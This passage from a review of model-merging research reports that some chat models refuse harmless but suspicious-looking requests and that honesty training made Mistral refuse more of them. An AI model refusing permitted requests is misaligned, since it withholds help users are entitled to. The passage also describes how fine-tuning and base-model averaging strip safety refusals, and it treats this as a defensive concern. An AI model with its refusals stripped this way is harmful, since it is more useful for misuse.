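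Adding the weight difference restored instruction following to the chat model's level but did not fix the format problem. The new model reached the right number on 73.2% of GSM8K problems but gave it in the required form on only 49.5%, while the original chat model scored almost the same on both measures. A developer whose software reads the model's answers would notice this loss.

Surprisingly, the new model beat the original chat model on most of these tests. If the base model had not changed, adding Llama 3's instruction difference would have recreated the chat model. The new model followed every instruction in about 12 more of IFEval's 541 prompts, which could be chance, but its 3.7-point gain on MMLU is less likely to be. News training may have contributed, since it also raised the MMLU scores of the base and chat models by more than a point.

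Alternatively, Jindal and colleagues may have mistakenly used the difference from Llama 3.1, a later version. When they deliberately added that difference to the Llama 3 base model without any news training, the model scored 37.5% on whole IFEval prompts and 66.0% on MMLU, close to the results in the table.

That experiment also shows that the difference can work across versions. Averaged over all the tests, the Llama 3 base model scored 64.3% with the Llama 3.1 difference added, compared with 62.9% for Llama 3's own chat model. The Llama 3.1 base model scored 62.0% with the Llama 3 difference added, below the 64.4% of its own chat version.

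The method hardly worked between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights. Adding the Qwen2.5 weight difference raised the Qwen2 base model's score on whole IFEval prompts only from 14.1% to 14.2%. Jindal and colleagues point to the models' small size, but even Qwen2's own chat training raised the score only to 15.7%. The weights of the two versions may also differ too much for the method to work.

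None of the test questions were about the news articles, so the results don't show how much the models learned from the articles or whether adding the difference erased any of it. Jindal and colleagues also did not instruction-tune the news-trained base model in the usual way, so their results don't show how the shortcut compares with full training.

### Three tests in finance

In *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024) started from a chat model, the option Jindal and colleagues advise against. They trained Llama 3 70B Instruct on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mixed with a little general text. After 20 billion tokens, the model's scores were lower on all four groups of general tests, including TruthfulQA.

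They then used TIES to merge this model with the original chat model, which recovered much of the loss. The merged model was less accurate than the specialist at classifying financial text but still much more accurate than the original. It beat both on ConvFinQA, a benchmark of questions about financial tables. Merging can therefore help even when the developer has started from the chat model, at least with 70 billion weights. However, the published merge settings list the specialist and the Llama 3 base model but not the chat model, so it is unclear how much of each change the merge contained.

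The specialist also predicted general text better than the original chat model, although its test scores had fallen. Siriwardhana and colleagues take this as a sign that its general knowledge was intact. The improvement may only mean that the specialist had returned to predicting raw text, as base models do, since chat training tends to make models worse at that.

Hirano and Imajo built their finance model in the standard way, by training a Japanese base model with 14 billion weights on 370 million tokens of financial text and then adding the instruction difference. On 360 finance-related requests, which GPT-4o marked out of 10, the new model scored 2.58 and the original chat model 0.03. A score that low suggests the chat model was failing to answer at all, and in one published example it produced no output, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method. On multiple-choice finance tests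 the two were nearly equal, at 49.4% and 49.1%. The translation score fell from 2.68 in the original base model to 0.30, perhaps because both kinds of training used only Japanese.

In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how weight changes from different domains combine, leaving out chat training. They used three models that other groups had built from the Llama 3 8B base model by continued pretraining on finance, mathematics and Japanese. The weights of the mathematics and Japanese models had turned 9 to 12 degrees away from those of the base model, compared with about 3 to 4 degrees for fine-tuned Llama 2 models from earlier studies. Merging methods designed for fine-tuned models therefore have to combine larger changes here.

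On 18 finance tasks, the base model averaged 24.9, the mathematics model 23.9 and the finance model 35.9. Merging the mathematics and base models gave an average of 27.4, more than either model alone. Combining that merged model with a similar merge of the finance and base models gave 38.9, the best result. Adding the Japanese model lowered the average from 38.9 to 37.8 with task arithmetic, and from 38.4 to 31.6 with TIES.

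Ueda and colleagues describe the first of these gains as recovering general knowledge, but they tested only finance tasks. They also tried nine settings for each merge and reported the best, apparently chosen on the same tasks, which makes small gains unreliable. The drop after adding a third specialist is more convincing because it occurred even with the best of the nine settings.

### Adding refusals to a medical model

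Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to safety in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, and called the method MergeAlign. They added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and the base model to medicine and finance models built from Llama 3 8B.

For comparison, they trained the specialists with ORPO, a form of preference training. The table shows the medical results. Its safety columns give the percentage of replies that a judge model labelled safe, on 3,021 BeaverTails prompts and on 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

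| Version | Medicine | BeaverTails | Provoking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base model | 51.59 | 70.87 | 22.61 |
| Llama 3 chat model | 58.07 | 99.30 | 98.78 |
| Medical specialist | 61.37 | 67.80 | 29.74 |
| Specialist, preference training with LoRA | 59.75 | 81.46 | 45.82 |
| Specialist, full preference training | 58.58 | 89.55 | not reported |
| SLERP | 62.20 | 95.46 | 92.26 |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 99.67 | 98.33 |

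MergeAlign made the specialist about as safe as Meta's chat model without lowering the specialist's medical score. BeaverTails overstates how safe the specialist was before merging, since even the base model's replies were safe 71% of the time. The prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies separate the models more clearly. On those, MergeAlign raised the specialist's share of safe replies from 29.7% to 98.3%.

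The comparison with preference training is uneven. Thakkar and colleagues used only 7,000 examples for preference training, whereas Meta used more than 10 million human-annotated examples for its chat model, according to Jindal and colleagues. MergeAlign reuses the results of Meta's much larger effort. A developer with few resources would probably do better with MergeAlign, but the experiment doesn't show that merging weights is a better way to make a model safer than training it. The choice of training data also mattered, since the LoRA version reached 86.13 on BeaverTails and 60.29 on medicine with a different preference dataset.

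Adding the chat difference made the finance model similarly safe and barely changed its average score on finance tests, which went from 74.5 to 74.1. Individual scores changed more. Its score for judging the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3, while its score on ConvFinQA, which tests skill with financial tables, fell from 74.4 to 67.6.

SLERP gave slightly better medical scores than MergeAlign but was less safe. A simple explanation is that SLERP divides the weight between the two models. In the version Thakkar and colleagues used, the middle layers came entirely from the specialist and so contained none of the chat training. Scaling down either model's changes in MergeAlign also made its results worse. Thakkar and colleagues suggest instead that SLERP causes more interference because it changes all the parameters, but MergeAlign can change them all too.

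The main results don't include harmless requests, so the merged models may also refuse some of those. This matters for a medical model because ordinary questions about drugs or poisoning can look dangerous.

### Why the mathematics model got worse

Thakkar and colleagues also added the Qwen2.5 chat difference to Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, each with 7 billion weights. The code model became safer and lost little of its programming ability. The mathematics model became less safe and worse at mathematics.

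One proposed explanation for the lower mathematics score is that mathematics relies on core reasoning abilities that are very sensitive to changes in the weights. This doesn't explain why the model also became less safe, or why its programming ability survived even though programming needs reasoning too.

Their own follow-up experiment is evidence against the idea that any change to the weights damages the model's mathematics. They used DARE to drop half of the weight changes at random and double the rest, which makes each set of changes about 1.4 times larger overall. If that idea were right, mathematics should have got worse. Instead, mathematics and safety both improved, though mathematics did not recover fully. Conflicts between the two sets of changes are a more likely cause, because only about a quarter of the weights keep both changes after DARE drops half of each set. Sigrist and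 Waldis had also found that merging these two Qwen models produced a model that did worse than either on the hardest mathematics test.

The drop in safety may instead come from meaningless replies written by a badly damaged model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard, which Thakkar and colleagues also used, sometimes labels such replies unsafe. Checking whether the replies are coherent would help to settle this. Adding random changes of the same size as the chat difference would test the sensitivity explanation directly.

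### Averaging with the model from before fine-tuning

The next two methods are for a chat model that has lost refusals during fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, simply averaged the chat model's weights from before and after the fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

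They trained with LoRA, so this amounts to multiplying the adapter's contribution by λ. For each task, they chose the λ that gave the best task score on held-out data. These values were around 0.5 to 0.6. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Task score: before → after → averaged | Harmfulness: before → after → averaged |
|---|---|---|
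| Reasoning | 0.61 → 0.68 → 0.69 | 1.2% → 14.8% → 6.4% |
| Medical conversations | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Code | 0.72 → 0.74 → 0.75 | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.93 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% |

*Harmfulness is the rate on the HEx-PHI requests.*

Averaging undid between 45% and 92% of the increase in harmfulness, kept all of the gain on the tasks, and needed no safety examples. Part of the fine-tuning was apparently unnecessary for the task and mainly damaged safety. A lower learning rate or shorter training might have avoided that part, but Farn and colleagues did not compare averaging with either.

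The medical result is less certain than it looks because the task score measures only how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. An answer containing a dangerous error could still score well if it otherwise used the right words.

SLERP was much less effective on the medical task, leaving harmfulness at 24.3%. This is puzzling because SLERP and plain averaging should give nearly the same weights for two models so close together. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, which could explain part of the gap. But they report that harmfulness rose faster with λ under SLERP.

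### Changing only the layers that have drifted

Averaging weakens the fine-tuning in every layer, including those where it did no harm. *SafeMERGE* tries to change only the harmful layers:

1. Train one LoRA adapter on the task.
2. Train a second adapter on 100 to 2,500 examples from a public safety dataset, with safe replies to harmful requests. This adapter can be reused for other tasks.
3. For each adapted layer, apply SafeLoRA's cosine test to the task adapter.
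4. If the cosine is below a threshold, replace that layer's change with a mixture of the two adapters' changes. Otherwise, leave it alone.

The mixture is

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}.$$

With α = 0.7, the method keeps 70% of the task change in a layer that fails the test, whereas SafeLoRA would keep only a projection of that change. The method altered 28 to 34 adapter layers, depending on the model.

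The next table shows results for four chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the harmfulness rate on the DirectHarm set of requests.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 22.7 / 5.0 | 73.8 / 11.3 | 58.4 / 18.2 | 54.6 / 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 27.4 / 27.8 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 77.0 / 22.1 |
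| Safety examples in the training data | 26.0 / 7.5 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 77.8 / 12.5 |
| Merged with the chat model | 25.9 / 9.5 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 65.7 / 17.7 |
| SafeLoRA | 26.2 / 10.2 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 27.0 / 7.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 | 72.9 / 8.2 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE had the lowest harmfulness rate for every model, tying with mixed-in safety examples on Llama 2, and lost almost none of the accuracy. It made three of the four models safer than their original chat versions. Merging with the chat model (the row based on Farn and colleagues' method) also reduced harm but kept only half of Qwen2.5's gain in accuracy. A different λ might have worked better for Qwen2.5.

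SafeMERGE's advantage over averaging may come mainly from the safety adapter, since averaging uses no safety data. The fairest way to measure how much choosing layers contributes would be to compare it with mixing the safety adapter into every layer. *SafeMERGE* reports that raising the threshold, which changes more layers, improved safety but reduced accuracy, so the choice of layers seems to matter. The best thresholds were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

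Choosing layers by how far their weights had moved worked badly. For Llama 3.1, it lowered accuracy to 42.1% and still left 17.4% of replies harmful. The original model's accuracy was 73.8%, and such a large gap suggests that something else also went wrong in this test. Still, the result doesn't support using distance alone to find the layers responsible.

General ability scores hardly changed under SafeMERGE. For Llama 2, the MMLU result is weak evidence of this, because the original model's listed score of 23.6% is about what guessing would produce, and Li and Lee had measured 46.6% for the same model. A second judge model gave similar safety trends. As with MergeAlign, the main comparison doesn't test responses to harmless requests.

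## Merging for helpfulness, honesty and calibration

Chat training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, be useful, avoid making things up, and not sound certain when it is probably wrong. Training for one aim can undo progress on another, so researchers have tested whether merging models preserves more of these qualities at once.

### Five preference-trained models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with mixing their training data. They started from two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and sorted ten public sets of preference data into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, and helpfulness combined with each of the other two. For merging, they trained a separate model on each group and combined the five. For mixing, they trained one model on a selection from all ten sets.

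The helpfulness score averages eight tests, including mathematics, code and conversation. The honesty score is the share of replies to 500 questions in which GPT-4 found nothing made up. The harmlessness score averages the share of safe replies to harmful requests (Salad-Bench) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered (OR-Bench).

The best mixing method, Hummer, filters out data in which the aims conflict. The best merging method was RESM, which the researchers developed themselves. RESM splits each weight difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition, makes the parts from different models point in different directions, and adds them up.

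| Version | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies | Harmless requests answered | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | |
| Mixed data (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral, original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | |
| Mixed data (Hummer) | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
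| Plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

*Overall gain is the average percentage improvement over the original model on the three aims.*

RESM had the highest overall gain for both models. With Llama 3, most of its lead came from answering harmless requests, which the original model usually refused. The merged model's replies to harmful requests became slightly less safe. If only those replies counted towards harmlessness, the overall gain would be 2.5% for mixed data, 2.9% for RESM and 3.3% for the plain average. Merging would still do at least as well as mixing the data, but RESM, the more elaborate method, would have no advantage over plain averaging.

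RESM's rule for choosing how many components to keep in each layer may also have very little effect. The rule keeps between 20% and 80% of them, depending on how many weights changed by less than 0.1. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by far less than that. If that holds here, nearly every weight falls below the threshold and the rule keeps about 80% of the components in every layer.

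The honesty results are too noisy to rank the methods. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. For Mistral, every merged or mixed model scored slightly below the original.

### Which aims conflicted

Yang and colleagues conclude that training for helpfulness also improved honesty and harmlessness, while training for either of those two weakened the other. In Mistral, however, honesty training raised the share of safe replies from 78.1% to 84.0%, but cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 74.7% to 60.8%. The model had apparently become more cautious about harmful and harmless requests alike, so honesty training conflicted with answering harmless requests rather than with refusing harmful ones.

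Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, but lowered Llama 3's by only 0.2 points, or about one question. Helpfulness training also lowered Mistral's honesty score, by 1.6 points. The largest drop came from training on data that combined helpfulness with harmlessness, which cut Mistral's score to 50.6.

Training on one group of data after another can reintroduce forgetting. Llama 3's honesty score rose to 56.0 after training on helpfulness and honesty, then fell to 52.2 after training on helpfulness and harmlessness. Merging separately trained models avoids having to choose a training order.

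### The alignment tax

Preference training can also damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

An early study found that averaging reduces this tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small base model, and then trained it to earn higher scores from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. In the main experiments, the model wrote 32 replies to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. As its rewards rose, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while its common sense improved at first and then declined.

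Averaging the weights from before and after this preference training gave a better trade-off between reward and lost abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and using LoRA. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the replayed text was four times as large as the preference data. The replayed text was still a tiny sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining, so it may not have covered many of the abilities at risk.

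The effect of averaging varied by layer, and averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the older abilities. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers compute basic features, such as representations of words, which both kinds of task use. They therefore gave each third of the network its own mixing weight. For Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built from Mistral 7B, this reduced the tax but did not eliminate it. The reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and GPT-4 preferred the model's replies slightly more often than before.

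The paper recommends a mixing weight of 0.2. Under its formula, the merged model would keep only a fifth of the change from preference training, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that alignment did not suffer. The 0.2 may instead be the earlier model's share, so anyone using the method should test both readings.

The earlier model had already learned to follow instructions, so averaging with it could undo only the preference training. Averaging with a base model also reverses part of the instruction tuning. The main reason to average with a base model anyway is that chat training tends to make a model overconfident.

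### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

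$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\rvert,$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 65% right, its calibration error is

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

Good calibration does not require high accuracy. On four-option questions, a model that always gave each option 25% would be perfectly calibrated and useless.

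### More accurate but less reliable about its confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU, using the probability each model gave to each answer option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of error. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 57.0% while its calibration error rose from 6 to 38 points.

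Accuracy and overconfidence can rise together because accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its preferred answers and is right 60% of the time, so it is well calibrated. If training raises that probability to 95% without changing the answers, accuracy stays at 60% and the model becomes overconfident by 35 points. Training can also correct a few answers, which raises accuracy but can still leave confidence much too high.

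Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research. Reward models often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct, so a model trained on those scores learns to be confident. Preference training can also concentrate probability on one favoured answer and leave little for other plausible ones.

The chat model's activations may contain better information about its uncertainty than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in base models' activations that track confidence. Adding these directions to the chat versions' activations changed the confidence those models stated. The information may survive in the chat model without properly affecting its answers, as with the fine-tuned models that could still distinguish harmful requests.

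### Averaging a chat model with its base model

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* tested averaging as a remedy on models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers mainly used SLERP, but plain averaging gave similar accuracy and calibration. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B.

| Chat model's share | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen safety | Hazardous knowledge |
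|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4 | 2.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 20% | 43.9 | 12.5 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 21.9 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 60% | 43.8 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| 80% | 42.1 | 39.5 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 43.0 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 100% (chat) | 39.8 | 53.3 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

*Calibration error is for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points. For ToxiGen, higher is safer. Hazardous knowledge is accuracy on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so lower is safer.*

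The merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than both the base model and the chat model when the chat model's share was between 10% and 70%. At 40%, it scored 1.9 points above the base model and 4.4 points above the chat model, with less than half the chat model's calibration error. But it lost almost two thirds of the IFEval gain from chat training. Calibration and instruction following always stayed between the levels of the two original models.

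The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the best results. A merge weighted 90% toward its chat version scored 49.8% on MMLU-Pro, higher than either parent model. Merging also reduced calibration error from 47.8 to 34.1 points and lowered the IFEval score by only 3 points.

The same mixture did much more harm to Llama 3.1 8B. The paper highlights the model's results on a set of reasoning problems, where calibration error fell from 19.8 to 7.4 points and accuracy rose slightly. But the model's IFEval score fell from 73.0 to 39.2, a drop that the main discussion does not mention. Some of the IFEval results may be faulty. For Qwen2.5 7B with a 60% chat share, SLERP scored 53.4 and plain averaging scored 32.7, although the two merges were within a point of each other in accuracy on every other test.

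The accuracy gains may also be smaller in normal use, because the models had to answer these tests without reasoning first. The same was true of most of the tests that didn't show Racka's losses. On the hard mathematics problems, which require a written solution, no merge clearly beat the chat model it was made from.

Adding more than the full chat difference made the model worse. At twice the difference, Gemma 3 12B scored 10.3 on IFEval and 0.6% on hard mathematics and was even more overconfident.

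A developer who only wants better calibration has easier options. One is to adjust the model's confidence afterwards using questions with known answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that one such method, Platt scaling, cut calibration error by 88%. Another is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then ask whether it is correct. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this, calibration error fell by an average of 9.8 points. Neither method changes the weights, so neither affects instruction following or refusals. Merging also made the model's answers more varied, which these methods can't do, and one merged model was better than either parent at predicting how groups of people would answer survey questions.

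### Is a merge at least as safe as the base model?

The 90% merge of Gemma 3 12B lost almost nothing on the ability tests, but it lost about two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement from chat training. The 90% merge of Qwen2.5 7B lost all of that improvement, as its score fell from 82.8 to 58.1. Hazardous knowledge barely changed in either model.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that this adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and any merge between it and the chat model is inherently at least as safe. The paper's figures don't support the second claim. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. The differences are small and may be chance, but they give no sign that a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. Most merges also scored higher than both parents on hazardous knowledge, with Gemma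 3 12B merges up to 2.6 points above their base. These increases are small and resemble the merges' gains on MMLU-Pro.

Mathematics doesn't guarantee such a minimum either, since a network's behaviour does not have to change steadily as its weights move from one model to another. A merge can be less safe than both parents, just as it can be more accurate than both. Hammoud and colleagues had already produced a merge of three models that was less safe than any of them.

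The base model is also a poor standard for judging misuse. It often fails to follow requests, so a merged model that follows instructions but has lost its refusals could be more useful to someone with a harmful aim. Neither safety test measures this, because WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions and ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about minority groups. The program used for the tests includes a version of ToxiGen in which the model only judges whether a statement is hateful. If the researchers used that version, the falling scores mean that the model became worse at recognising hateful text, and they are weak evidence of what it would write.

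A developer replacing a chat model with a merge needs to know how the merge compares with that chat model. Averaging restored refusals for Farn and colleagues because their earlier model was the safer one. Here the earlier model is less safe than the chat model, so averaging will probably weaken refusals, and the developer would have to measure by how much.
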